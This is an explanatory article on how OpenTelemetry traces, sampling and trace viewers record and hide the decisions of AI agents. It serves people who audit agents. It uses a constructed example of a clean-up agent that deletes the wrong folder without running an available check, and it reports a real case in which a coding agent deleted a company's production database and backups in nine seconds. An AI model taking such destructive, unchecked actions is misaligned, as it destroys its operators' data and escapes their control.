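This is probably the most useful distinction in the conventions for judging decisions, because it helps show whether the programmer or the model chose the next step. Suppose the company had built the clean-up as a workflow that lists the volumes, searches the runbook and deletes whatever the page recommends. The missing check would then be a flaw in the programmer's design. Under `invoke_agent`, the model chose the steps, so the reviewer has to ask why it left out the check. The label is only as reliable as the code that records it. An agent can also run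 inside a workflow, so a reviewer should look at the span immediately above the step in question.

### Several traces, one conversation

A trace often covers a single turn, so a longer exchange produces several traces. Langfuse groups these into sessions, and OpenTelemetry's counterpart is the attribute `gen_ai.conversation.id`. A viewer can collect all spans with the same conversation id, even from different traces, and sort them by time.

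Agent Timeline, a view in Honeycomb's monitoring product, requires the id on every span in a conversation. Honeycomb also advises developers to give each agent a unique name when several work together.

The conventions are less strict and require the id only when it is available. Recording libraries should include it when the framework manages the conversation's history or the supplier's server stores that history. If an application keeps its own history, its developers can choose whether to add the id. Without it, the earlier turns may be in the same database with nothing connecting them.

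Earlier turns can change how a reviewer judges a run. If the engineer in the example had listed the protected folders in an earlier message, the deletion would look much worse. A full record of the messages sent to the model would normally include that message. A reviewer with only the spans' names and times would need the conversation id to find the earlier trace, and might not otherwise know it existed.

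### When one agent calls another

Work passed between agents can also end up in separate traces, even within one request. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at IBM for engineers who look after computer systems. An orchestrating agent passes an engineer's request to specialised agents, including one that writes data queries and another that draws charts. The agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025.

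Five of the system's six agents record their model and tool calls with software built on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log. Anyone following a request from one agent to another has to join the logs. Siddharth and colleagues note that sending the trace context (the trace id and current span id) over A2A would let them follow the request directly.

Without the trace context, the second agent has no parent for its first span and starts a new trace. A request that the orchestrator hands to the chart-drawing agent might then produce two trees (the details are invented):

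```
Trace 11
  invoke_agent orchestrator
    invoke_agent charts (client)

Trace 12
  invoke_agent charts
    chat
    execute_tool draw_chart
```

If the orchestrator's software sends its trace context with the task, the chart agent's spans fall into place beneath the client span:

```
Trace 11
  invoke_agent orchestrator
    invoke_agent charts (client)
      invoke_agent charts
        chat
        execute_tool draw_chart
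```

If the traces stay separate, a reviewer has to match them by time or by the wording of the request, which is unreliable when the system handles several similar requests at once.

In IBM's system, someone who reads only one agent's log could easily blame the wrong agent. The orchestrator applies keyword rules first and asks a model to choose an agent only if no rule matches. Of the 351 requests in the test set, 30 should have gone to the query-writing agent. Most of these used phrases such as "Show me", and the rules either sent them to the chart agent or failed to route them. The chart agent's log would show it struggling with a request meant for another agent. The orchestrator's record would show that the error happened during routing and that a fixed rule, not a model, made the choice.

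Siddharth and colleagues tested each agent separately rather than in complete workflows, so their results don't show how often a reviewer would fail to join the logs. A shared conversation id would at least let a viewer find both traces. It wouldn't identify which of the orchestrator's steps had started the second agent, and an orchestrator may start the same agent several times.

### Versions and status

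Every release of the OpenTelemetry conventions from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the GenAI part, according to Greptime's history, and the next release moved it elsewhere.

| Version | Main changes for agent traces |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Combined attributes for the chat history replace one event per message; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Tool definitions and details of tool calls; an event for evaluation results |
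| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | `retrieval` span; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Tool name required in the name of an `execute_tool` span; `invoke_workflow`; separate definitions for remote and in-process agents |
| 1.42 | GenAI conventions move to their own repository |

A single company's traces may mix old and new attribute names. OpenTelemetry told the makers of libraries based on version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep producing the old names by default and let users opt in to the new ones. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss any spans that still use the older `gen_ai.system`.

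OpenTelemetry had set up the new repository by May 22, 2026, when it had 123 open issues. Wang dates the move to June and says its purpose was to let the GenAI conventions change on their own schedule. In the old registry, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* marks the attributes as moved. Wang warns that the old definitions are labeled deprecated because of this move, not because OpenTelemetry has abandoned them.

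By June 2026, version 1.37 of the conventions had replaced the `gen_ai.system` attribute. Some coverage still treated the conventions as finished. That month, Business Tech Navigator described a "standardized span hierarchy" and mistook `gen_ai.system` for its root span.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions were not stable as of early December 2026. In April, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's page on model calls both labelled them "Development". *Moved*, the notice at the old address, links to the new repository, whose front page in June listed no releases and had only the word "TODO" under the heading for the schema's address. The Development label was still in place when Wang checked on August 21 and when Holloran wrote on December 4. The idea that the conventions were stable may have come from OpenTelemetry's own graduation in May, or from the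 few general attributes, such as the error type, that the GenAI pages do mark as stable.

The attribute names also still appear to be changing. OpenTelemetry's April pages call the count of tokens written to a cache `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, while Holloran's December code has `cache_write` in place of `cache_creation`. Holloran advises developers to pin the version of their recording library and not to build a dashboard whose attribute names they can't change. In May, Greptime thought the core concepts had settled and called building on them "a reasonable bet." That seems fair for someone who reads traces by hand, since a renamed token count does little harm. Relying on the names is riskier for automatic checks, which may stop finding the attribute they depend on without anyone noticing.

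### A span for planning

A `chat` span can contain a plan, a decision about one tool or a final answer, and its name is the same in each case. In April 2026, Krishnachaitanyakc (2026), in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, proposed a separate `plan` operation. The proposal, pull request 3594 to OpenTelemetry's conventions, considers an agent that has given a wrong answer. If the agent broke the task down badly, a developer should change its prompt. If a tool returned stale data, the developer should fix the tool. The proposal's sample trace doesn't make clear which of these happened:

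```
invoke_agent research_agent     1200 ms
  chat                           400 ms
  execute_tool web_search        350 ms
  execute_tool summarize         200 ms
  chat                           250 ms
```

The first model call might be planning, some other reasoning or an attempt to answer directly. Krishnachaitanyakc would put it inside a 400-millisecond `plan` span and make the tool calls and the last model call siblings of that span.

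Krishnachaitanyakc prefers a separate planning span over a simpler attribute on the model call because planning has its own duration, can fail on its own and has its own place in the tree, as the parent of the model call that writes the plan. According to the proposal, tool calls have their own spans for the same reasons.

Any phase that the software starts and ends as a separate operation passes this test. CrewAI has an explicit planning step before its agents begin their tasks, and LlamaIndex has a component that splits a question into smaller ones before searching. Support in other frameworks is less certain. The proposal identifies only a private, deprecated function to attach to in LangChain, and it lists Google's agent kit as unverified. It therefore limits the proposed `plan` span to frameworks that expose an explicit planning boundary. Reflection, in which an agent reviews its own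 work, could pass the same test if a framework ran it as a separate step, but Krishnachaitanyakc left reflection and delegation for later proposals.

The test excludes a choice that a model makes during an ordinary call. In the 6 seconds of span 6 in the constructed run, the model processed the runbook page, settled on `/mnt/backup-old` and wrote the request to delete it. Software can't detect when in those 6 seconds the decision began or ended. The decision also can't produce an error status, because a request to delete the wrong folder is as well formed as one to delete the right folder. It has no branch of its own in the tree either, because the deletion appears beside the model call, not beneath it.

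An option the agent didn't take fails the test even more clearly. The agent never called the `check_mounts` tool, so the tool has no duration, status or place in the tree, although calling it might have saved the folder.

Where a framework does produce a `plan` span, a reviewer can use it to find the model call that wrote the plan. The span alone can't distinguish bad planning from bad execution, although the proposal implies it could. A poor plan can take as long as a good one and finish without an error, and the proposal adds no attributes, so the span has no field for the plan's content. The reviewer still has to read the model's reply, if it was recorded, and compare it with what the tools returned.

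OpenTelemetry appears to have adopted the `plan` operation. The pull request was still awaiting approval in April, but by August 21 Wang had found `plan` in the new repository, alongside `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`. Wrapping the first model call in a `plan` span would have made little difference to the clean-up run, because the agent chose the folder at least 70 seconds into the run, after the runbook search had returned its old page.

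## What the trace keeps and what it drops

By default, most agent software records that an operation happened and how long it took, but not what the model read or wrote. The trace of the clean-up run, for example, had eight spans, and none of them showed which folder the agent deleted. The people who set up the tracing choose whether to record the text, how much of it to store and which runs to keep. They have to choose before the run, because nobody can recover text that the software never recorded.

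### Why the text is missing

Sigelman and colleagues knew that the data passed between programs might help explain slow requests. They kept it out of Dapper because it could include information that some employees, including the engineers who read traces to fix performance problems, weren't allowed to see.

OpenTelemetry took the same position on language models. It leaves out instructions and messages by default because of storage costs, legal requirements, and the need to separate access to operational data from access to user data. Tool results, search queries and lists of retrieved documents are opt-in too. If a document list contains only identifiers and relevance scores, the reviewer still has to find out what each document contained on the day of the run.

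The privacy argument is stronger for agents than it was for web search. In one run, an agent may read a customer's emails, a contract and a password left in a configuration file. Each source may have its own access restrictions, but a trace with full text copies everything into one place that the whole engineering team may be able to read. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* explains that its agent leaves message content off because chat history "routinely contains PII [personally identifiable information], secrets, and internal documents".

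Leaving the text out makes many decisions impossible to review. In the clean-up run, the reviewer could see that the agent deleted something 6 seconds after the runbook search ended, but not what the runbook recommended, which folder the agent chose, or whether it had the `check_mounts` tool. Tool definitions matter here because an agent can't be at fault for skipping a tool it didn't have. They can be large, so OpenTelemetry recommends against recording them by default.

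### What four agents record

Claude Code has the most detailed controls. Tracing is off by default, and when it is turned on, the spans contain mainly times, names and token counts. Separate settings add the user's prompts, the model's answers, tool arguments, tool results, and complete model requests and responses. Turning on prompts also turns on answers, unless the team sets answers separately. With only prompts and answers on, a reviewer of the clean-up run could read the engineer's request and the agent's final message, but not the arguments of the deletion.

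Even with the setting for tool results turned on, a span records no output when a call raises an error, reads an image, or rereads a file whose contents haven't changed. A reader could misinterpret these gaps, because a blank output can mean that the tool failed, that it returned something the software doesn't record, or that nobody turned the setting on.

Claude Code sends complete requests as log events outside the trace, so they don't appear in the waterfall. Unless the setting for tool arguments is on, it also replaces the name of any tool from a user's own MCP server with `mcp_tool` in these events, which makes a lookup and a deletion look the same.

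Claude's Office add-ins record much more. A company can set up a collector, a program that receives spans and passes them on to storage. The add-ins then send it the user's prompts, the inputs and outputs of tools, and the addresses of open documents, but not the text of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* nevertheless promises a "complete, ordered transcript" of each session. If someone asks Claude in Excel whether a sales forecast is plausible, the trace will contain the question and the number of tokens in the answer, but not the answer itself. Anthropic doesn't receive a copy of these spans, so it can't replace any that the company's collector loses.

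OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, records sizes in its spans, including the number of messages and tool definitions sent to the model, the number of characters in each part of the prompt, and the length of a shell command, according to its *Exported spans and diagnostic events*. The command's length is little help in judging a decision, since `ls /mnt/a`, which lists a folder's contents, and `rm /mnt/a`, which tries to delete something, both have nine characters.

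| Agent | Text recorded by default | Text the settings can add |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None; tracing is off | Prompts, answers, tool arguments, tool results, complete requests and responses |
| Docker Agent | None; tracing is off | Prompts and responses, with one setting |
| Claude's Office add-ins | Prompts, tool inputs and outputs and document addresses, once a company sets up a collector | Longer excerpts of the same text |
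| OpenClaw | None; sizes and counts only | Chosen types of content, shortened and with sensitive parts removed |

### Previews, hashes and separate storage

A tracing tool can compromise between recording everything and recording nothing. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called llmmas-otel, which can record a short preview of a message between agents, a tool's arguments or a model's input, together with a SHA-256 hash. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a different one.

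In the clean-up run, a preview of the tool's arguments would probably be long enough to show `/mnt/backup-old`. A preview of the start of the model's input would help less, because the runbook page is near the end. If a reviewer has pieced the full input together from other records, they can check it against the hash. A match means the reconstruction is exact, while a mismatch shows only that something in it is wrong.

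Hashes don't protect short texts well. Claude Code can export a hash of a company's settings, but Anthropic makes this optional because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses until one matched. The same method would work on a folder name or a refund amount.

For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere under separate access rules and putting only a reference on the span. This seems the best arrangement for a company that expects to review its agents' decisions, because an engineer can investigate a slow tool without seeing customers' letters, and an authorised reviewer can still open them. OpenTelemetry also advises that recording libraries hand over the text for storage even when sampling will discard the trace. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not documented a common way to write the references, so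 some viewers may show only an address that the reviewer has to look up.

### Every call repeats the history

Text from an agent's run takes up a lot of space because the agent's software usually sends the whole conversation again with each call to the model. OpenTelemetry's attribute for input messages holds that whole history. If each call adds *k* tokens, the first call sends *k* tokens, the second sends 2*k*, and so on. Over *n* calls, the number of input tokens in the record is

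*k* + 2*k* + ... + *nk* = *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

For 200 calls that add 1,000 tokens each, this comes to 20.1 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are distinct. The record contains each token about 100 times on average.

At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, this one run produces about 80 MB of text. The input to the last call alone would take up as much space as nearly 1,900 Dapper spans, which averaged 426 bytes each. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would record about 800 GB daily before compression. Sigelman and colleagues report that Google's production clusters generated a little over a terabyte of sampled trace data a day.

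Most software therefore shortens the text. Anthropic sets a default limit of 60 KB for most of the text that Claude Code records. Tool arguments in its log events are limited to 512 characters per value and about 4,000 in total. In the 200-call run, a complete request would exceed 60 KB from about the 16th call. The newest messages come last in the history, so cutting off the end removes what the agent read just before it decided. Claude Code can avoid this by writing the complete requests to disk.

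The Office add-ins cut each prompt, tool input and tool output at 4,000 characters, unless the company changes the limit. They add `…[truncated]` at the end and record the full length of prompts and tool outputs. Claude Code also records the original length. Systems that receive the trace later may cut the text again without marking the cut. Anthropic warns that many storage systems shorten or drop values over their own limits, and that the whole span may be lost.

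These cuts change what the trace records, but not what the agent read. Suppose the runbook page in the clean-up run recommended deleting old backups, but a warning at the bottom said to run `check_mounts` first. A reviewer who saw only the first 4,000 characters might excuse the agent for skipping the check, even though the agent had read the warning. The reviewer can catch this mistake by looking at token counts. If the model's input grew by 6,000 tokens after the search and the viewer shows only about 1,000 tokens of text, the agent read far more than the reviewer can see.

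Software can also save space by recording only what is new in each call. Claude Code does this in its detailed tracing mode, which Anthropic recommends only for debugging. A late span then contains only the latest messages, so the reader has to collect the earlier ones from previous spans to reconstruct the model's input.

A reviewer can't reconstruct what the agent saw by adding up the earlier messages if the agent's software removed some of them. When a conversation approaches the model's limit, the software may replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Suppose the engineer listed the protected folders in the first message and the summary left the list out. A reviewer who collected all the earlier messages would conclude that the agent had ignored the list, when the agent could no longer see it. Claude Code and the Office add-ins both record that compaction took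 place and the number of tokens before and after, but not the summary. In Claude Code, a reviewer can find the summary if the team recorded complete requests and responses.

### Which runs survive sampling

Sampling removes whole runs from the record. Head sampling selects which traces to keep when each request starts, before the outcome is known. Dapper's first production version kept an average of one request in 1,024. In a test on web search, tracing every request raised the average response time by 16.3%. At sampling rates below one in 16, the slowdown was within the margin of error.

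Sigelman and colleagues argue that such heavy sampling does little harm, because a notable pattern that appears once in a busy service "will surface thousands of times." They make this claim only for high-volume services. A service with dozens of requests a second could trace them all without excessive overhead, and when the paper came out, Google was moving to a system that kept a larger share of requests from quieter services.

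Saving storage is a better reason to sample agent runs than saving time, because a long run produces a lot of text and tracing adds little delay. Dapper needed 204 nanoseconds to create and close a root span, while a call to a model often takes seconds.

In tail sampling, the decision comes later and depends on what is in the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) describes software that runs in the collector, groups spans by trace id and applies rules. It can keep every trace that contains an error, every trace longer than a set time, and a random percentage of the rest. According to OpenTelemetry's introduction to the method, programs have to send all their spans first. The collector can't recover a trace that head sampling has already discarded.

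Suppose a company runs the clean-up agent 10,000 times a day, and 20 of those runs are like the example, with a wrong deletion, no error and a duration of 88 seconds. The collector keeps all errors, all runs over 120 seconds and 1% of the rest. Each of the 20 bad runs then has only a 1% chance of surviving, and the probability that none of them does is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

The company would have no trace of any of the wrong deletions on about four days out of five. At Dapper's original sampling rate, it would have none on 98% of days.

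Dapper's argument still holds for a recurring fault. Over a week there would be 140 bad runs, and the chance that none of their traces were kept falls to about 24%. After 15 days it is just under 5%. Waiting that long may be acceptable for a slow web page, but by then the agent would have wrongly deleted 300 folders. Someone also has to notice the bad trace among the hundred or so that the 1% rule keeps each day, and its status and duration look normal.

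The argument fails when the reviewer needs to judge one particular decision. If the production team asks why the agent deleted its folder on Tuesday, traces of other runs can't show what the agent read then. There is a 1% chance that the company has the right trace. Even a trace kept after sampling will eventually be deleted. Dapper's users wanted to keep traces for at least two weeks, but a customer may complain about a refused refund a month later.

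Rules like these also make the stored traces unrepresentative of how the agent usually behaves. If 300 of the 10,000 runs fail or take too long, the collector keeps all of them and about 97 of the others, so about three-quarters of the stored runs are failures or slow runs. Dapper's newer scheme recorded the sampling probability with each trace so that analysts could correct their counts.

A better rule for this agent would select traces by the action itself. The collector can keep every trace in which an attribute has a chosen value, such as the tool name `delete_path`. It can also keep any trace that the agent's own software has marked, as in OpenTelemetry's example, which uses an attribute called `app.force_sample`. Either rule could save all 20 bad runs, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are risky. A rule that selects deletions would also miss runs in which the agent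 should have acted but did nothing.

The collector must also wait long enough before deciding whether to keep a trace. By default it decides 30 seconds after receiving the first span, according to Grafana Labs' *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*. In the clean-up run, the first model call ends at 18 seconds, so the decision would come at about 50 seconds, before the deletion at 76. A rule that looked for `delete_path` would find nothing. The 120-second rule would fail too, because the collector measures a trace's duration from the spans it has received by then, and an hour-long run could appear to have lasted less than a minute.

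A longer wait solves this problem, but the collector has to hold more traces in memory. Administrators can protect the collector by setting a maximum trace size, and it immediately drops any trace that exceeds the limit. The longest runs, which may contain the most agent decisions, are then the most likely to be dropped. Spans can also arrive after the collector has decided whether to keep a trace. Its long-term record of past decisions is off by default, so it can treat these late spans as a new trace. The viewer may then show the end of a run without its beginning.

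### Runs that stop halfway

OpenTelemetry libraries normally send a span only after it ends, because its duration isn't known before then. The root span ends last, so while an agent is working, the viewer may show finished steps with no agent span above them. If the agent's process crashes, the unfinished spans never arrive.

Finished spans can disappear as well. Claude Code sends them in batches, by default every 5 seconds, and Anthropic warns that anything still waiting is lost if somebody kills the process. Suppose the clean-up agent works the same way. It sends a batch at 75 seconds, and a server restart kills it at 78. This is all that reaches the viewer:

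```
(root span missing)
  chat example-model             0 to 18 s
  execute_tool list_volumes     18 to 20 s
  chat example-model            20 to 42 s
  execute_tool search_runbook   42 to 70 s
```

The folder is gone, but the last recorded step is a harmless search. The model call that selected the folder and the deletion had both finished, but their spans were not due to be exported until the batch at 80 seconds. Someone investigating the missing folder could easily rule this agent out.

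Spans may go missing even when the agent finishes normally. Claude Code tries to send the remaining spans before it exits, but only for a short time. If the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps working and drops its telemetry, and it reports an error only if the developer has turned on diagnostics. Spans for failed or cancelled model requests may also lack token counts, so a blank count doesn't mean the model processed no input.

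A live record kept elsewhere might fill some of these gaps. For example, OpenClaw produces progress signals during a run and makes them available to plugins. But its OpenTelemetry plugin doesn't export them as separate signals, so they won't appear in an ordinary trace viewer.

### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. OpenTelemetry's message format has a part for this text, which the project's Python library describes as reasoning "received from the model". If the model's provider withholds the reasoning, no setting in the agent's software can record it. Some providers send a summary instead, which may look like the full text in a viewer. Claude Code removes Claude's extended thinking from the requests and responses it records, even if a team has turned on every content setting.

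The output token count may still give a rough idea of how much the model reasoned, if the provider includes reasoning in it. For example, if a model call has 3,000 output tokens but the viewer shows only 50 words and a short tool request, the model probably wrote reasoning that is missing from the trace or appears there only as a summary.

In the clean-up run, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent never thought of `check_mounts` or considered and rejected it. Even the full reasoning might not show the true cause of the choice. Missing reasoning is less serious than missing messages or tool definitions, because whether a decision was sound depends on what the agent had read and what it could do.

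### Telling "it did not happen" from "it was not recorded"

A missing span is good evidence that a step didn't happen only if the software would have recorded that step. The evidence that the agent never called `check_mounts` is strong. The trace contains three other tool calls, so the software was recording tools. The root span arrived, so the run reached its end. The child spans fill all 88.04 seconds without a gap. A call that ran in parallel with another step would leave no gap, but for it to be missing from the trace, the software would have had to lose that one span and keep all the others.

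Before concluding that something did not happen, a reviewer should check the following:

1. Is the root span there, and does every parent id match a span in the trace? If not, the agent may still be running, its process may have died, or some spans may have gone missing.
2. Does the trace contain other steps of the same kind? If it has no tool calls at all, the recording code may not cover tools.
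3. Does a tool span follow every model call whose finish reason is `tool_calls`? If one is missing, the span may be lost or something may have blocked the call. Claude Code records a blocked call as a `tool_decision` event with the value "reject", and OpenClaw marks the tool's span as blocked.
4. Are there gaps in the times or the numbering? A gap in the waterfall may hide a step, although ordinary code may also have been running. Claude Code numbers the log events from each process, so a missing number suggests a lost event.
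5. Is the text missing everywhere or only here? If no span from that week has any text, content capture was probably off. If only one result is blank, its recorded size may show that the tool did return something.
6. Is the text complete? The reviewer should look for a truncation mark and compare the visible text with its original length or the token count.
7. Did the agent lose part of its history before the decision? A compaction record, or a sharp fall in input tokens from one call to the next, suggests that it did.
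8. Did the agent have the tool it failed to use? If the trace has no tool definitions, the answer may be in the version of the agent's configuration that was live that day.
9. If the whole run is missing, would the sampling rules have kept it? The company can compare its own count of runs with the collector's counts. OpenTelemetry's tail sampler counts the traces it keeps and discards, and measures how long after a decision late spans arrive.
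10. Does any other system have a record of the step? The staging server's own logs may show the deletion even if the agent's trace does not.

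## What the tree, waterfall and flame graph show and hide

Even if every span of the clean-up run reaches the viewer, the reviewer still has to notice the one that records the damaging deletion. That span can be obvious in one view and almost invisible in another.

### The clean-up run in three views

Many viewers put the tree and the waterfall side by side, so that each row has a name on the left and a bar on the right:

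```
                              0 s                                     88 s
invoke_agent cleanup          ============================================
  chat example-model          =========
  execute_tool list_volumes            =
  chat example-model                    ===========
  execute_tool search_runbook                      ==============
  chat example-model                                             ===
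  execute_tool delete_path                                          |
  chat example-model                                                ======
```

The deletion is easy to find in the tree because its row is as tall as any other and the name `delete_path` stands out in a list of eight. The rows show in order that the agent listed the volumes, searched the runbook and then deleted something. The indentation adds little because the agent's loop started all seven steps, so they sit at the same depth. A longer run would be harder to read. An agent that makes 200 model calls and 200 tool calls produces about 400 rows, and half of them have the same name.

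The waterfall shows that the model calls took 58 of the 88 seconds and the runbook search took 28. The deletion is the thin stroke towards the right. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, it would be 0.45 pixels wide, while the runbook search would be 318.

A flame graph of Gregg's original kind merges the four model calls into one box and sorts the boxes by name:

| Box above `invoke_agent cleanup`, from left to right | Calls merged | Time | Share of the width |
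|---|---|---|---|
| `chat example-model` | 4 | 58 s | 65.9% |
| `execute_tool delete_path` | 1 | 0.04 s | 0.045% |
| `execute_tool list_volumes` | 1 | 2 s | 2.3% |
| `execute_tool search_runbook` | 1 | 28 s | 31.8% |

The flame graph clearly shows that the model took two-thirds of the time. It doesn't show that the agent searched the runbook before deleting the folder, because it sorts boxes alphabetically and puts the deletion to the left of the search. It also merges the model call that chose the folder into one box with three others.

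The "flame graph" in the Weights & Biases trace viewer is a flame chart. It would show the clean-up run in two rows, one for the agent and one for the seven steps end to end, and the deletion's bar would be as thin as in the waterfall.

A reviewer can use more than one view. OpenSearch's *Agent Graph & Path* describes a viewer with a tree, a timeline and a graph of boxes and arrows, in which selecting a span in one view highlights it in the other two. For the clean-up run, the tree is a sensible place to start.

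### What the shape of a run reveals

The waterfall is the best view for seeing whether steps ran at the same time. Suppose a research agent starts three sub-agents that each work for 40 seconds. If they run in parallel, the waterfall shows three bars lined up one above another, spanning 40 seconds, and if they run one after another, the bars form a staircase spanning two minutes. *ClawTrace* (2026) describes a tracing tool for OpenClaw agents with this kind of timeline, which helps operators spot steps that could run in parallel and clusters of redundant calls.

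Overlapping bars can also show that a decision was made without a particular result. For example, one sub-agent might check a supplier's prices while another writes a recommendation. If the writer's last model call started before the price check returned anything, the recommendation can't have taken the new prices into account. If the prices arrived before that call, they may still have had no effect on what the model wrote.

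Retries and loops appear as repeated spans. VoltAgent's *Waterfall View* recommends the waterfall for seeing how retries fan out and which step failed first. This works when the model retries by calling a tool again, since each call has its own tool span. But automatic retries of a model call may be hidden inside one long `chat` span.

A loop can be easier to read in a graph than in a waterfall. Langfuse's *Agent Graphs* describes a view that merges all steps with the same name into one box with a counter, such as `retrieve_docs (3/3)`, and draws a loop as a cycle. A second view gives every call its own box. A high count is worth investigating. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs in which coding agents worked on command-line tasks. In 15% of them, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repeating the same approach after the run had become unrecoverable.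 These runs accounted for 29% of all the steps that the failed agents wasted. The models date from 2025, so current agents may fail at different rates. The counter can't distinguish a useless loop from steady progress, because it shows the same number whether an agent reads 30 different files or the same file 30 times.

A stall appears as a long bar, or as a gap if no span covers the wait. Adaline, which offers its own trace viewer, advises developers to check the waterfall before editing a prompt to speed up an agent, because the slow part may be a tool or search service that the prompt doesn't affect. In the clean-up run, the 28-second runbook search is the obvious place to save time.

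Cost usually appears as a number beside each row of the tree. A viewer could also draw a flame graph whose widths represent dollars or tokens instead of seconds. That would help users find an expensive sub-agent, but the graph would omit the deletion, because running the deletion tool uses no tokens.

### A wrong choice that Dapper could show

The structure of a trace can show bad choices as well as slow operations. The best evidence comes from Google's Ads Review team, which checked advertisements for policy breaches. Its service used a large database with read-only replicas and read-write masters, which took more resources to query. While rebuilding part of the service, the team found in Dapper's traces a number of queries that went to a master when a replica would have been enough. Sigelman and colleagues report that the team could then account for direct uses of the masters and guarantee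 important rules about the system's behavior.

The engineers could see these queries because the mistake was in which server the program called, and Dapper recorded the server for every call. The queries would have been visible even if they were fast and returned no errors. The engineers also had a simple rule to check the calls against, that a query should use a replica unless it needs the master, and they could apply it without reading the advertisements.

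The same method works for some decisions by agents. If an agent's instructions restrict it to a test database, a span for a call to the production database is enough to show the breach. Such checks can run automatically. Sigelman and colleagues mention tools at Google that used Dapper's data to check whether sensitive services followed specified communication patterns. A company could search its agents' traces for any call to `delete_path` not preceded by a call to `check_mounts`.

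In the clean-up run, however, the agent chose a suitable tool. The engineer had asked for more space, and deleting old files is a reasonable way to get it. The mistake was in one of the tool's arguments, the folder name. The tree would look the same if the agent had deleted a folder that nobody needed. The equivalent mistake in Ads Review would be querying the proper replica about the wrong advertisement.

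### Long bars and short disasters

Grafana's *Read the span waterfall* says that "a wider bar is a slower step" and advises readers to look below the top bar for the longest one. In the clean-up run, that bar is the runbook search. The search did matter, because it returned an outdated page, but the advice identifies it only by luck. If the search had taken half a second, the page would have been just as outdated, but the longest bar would have been the model call that requested the search.

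How long a step takes depends mainly on the system that carries it out. In *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026), a Google search and the browsing that followed took about 80 seconds on average, while a call to the model took about 3. In the web agent that *MyAG* (2026) examines, the slowest action was waiting, which averaged 7.82 seconds, compared with 3.66 for a click. Because a waterfall sizes each step by its duration, it would give the wait about twice as much space as a click, even if the click placed an order.

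A destructive action can be so quick that it takes up very little of a waterfall. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes car-rental software. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying it took a single call to the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). If the agent had been working for an hour, those nine seconds would occupy 2.5 pixels of a 1,000-pixel waterfall.

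Combining many runs in a flame graph doesn't make a short action easier to see. Over 1,000 runs like the clean-up run, the deletions add up to 40 seconds out of 88,040, which is still 0.045% of the graph's width. Merging also mixes good decisions with bad ones, because each box is labelled with the tool's name and not the folder's. If only two of the 1,000 runs had deleted the wrong folder, those two deletions would share a box with 998 harmless ones.

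Software that looks for problems automatically can have the same weakness. *EffGen* (2026) presents a framework for agents built on small models and includes rules for finding bottlenecks. One rule flags an agent that takes more than 1.5 times as long as the average agent in the run, and another flags a run with more than two failed events. The clean-up run has only one agent and no failed events, so neither rule would flag it.

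### When every step is on the critical path

When steps overlap, the longest bar may not be the one that delayed the request. Some viewers therefore mark the critical path, the chain of steps that determined when the request finished. The request can finish sooner only if a step on this path is shortened.

Yandex Cloud's *Critical path* describes one way to find the critical path. The software starts at the root span and picks the child that finished last. It then looks at the children that ended before that one started, picks the last of those to finish, and repeats this step back to the beginning. It does the same with the children of each span it picks.

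In Dapper's five-server request, C is on the critical path because it finished after B. B was still running when C started, so it is not on the path, and an engineer who wants a faster page can ignore it. Within C, the method selects E and then D. Google used critical paths to investigate its slowest searches, and Sigelman and colleagues report that most of them had network trouble along the path. Uber later built a tool for the same purpose. Uber's *CRISP Critical Path Analysis for Microservice Architectures* treats a trace as a graph of parallel work, with child spans marking where work branches off and rejoins.

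In the clean-up run, this method keeps all seven steps on the path. The last step to finish was the final model call, and the step that ended just before it began was the deletion. Before that came the model call that chose the folder, then the runbook search, and so on back to the first call. Every step delays the next because this agent waits for each tool result before it calls the model again.

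When sub-agents run in parallel, critical path analysis can leave some of them out, but it may leave out the step that matters. For example, if an agent starts three sub-agents at once and waits 90 seconds for all of them to finish, the critical path runs through the slowest. If another sub-agent finished in 25 seconds and returned a false sales figure that ended up in the final report, the source of the error is off the path.

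### Calls that succeed and do harm

A viewer normally marks a span as failed when its status is "Error". OpenSearch, for example, adds a red "ERR" badge. The clean-up run would have no badges, because the deletion tool executed the model's call as specified.

Under OpenTelemetry's rules, "Ok" means that a developer or operator has validated that the operation completed successfully. Recording libraries should generally leave the status as "Unset" unless there is an error, so in many traces the harmful deletion would have no status. The clean-up agent's software, however, sets Ok whenever a call returns. This can hide errors, because once a span is Ok, software should ignore later attempts to change its status, and analysis tools should suppress any errors they would otherwise have reported for it.

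OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* applies the general rules for recording errors to model calls too, so the call that chose the folder would have no badge either.

Tools can also give bad results without reporting an error. In *SilentProbe* (2026), four calls to a commercial people-search service differed only in the spelling and format of two parameters, and all four returned HTTP 200, the success code. One call used the job title `vice_president`, which the service didn't recognise, and got no results. Another contained a badly formatted range for company size, which the server ignored, returning 160,884 records, most from companies of the wrong size. An agent could easily conclude from the empty result that there were no vice-presidents, and its trace would contain no errors.

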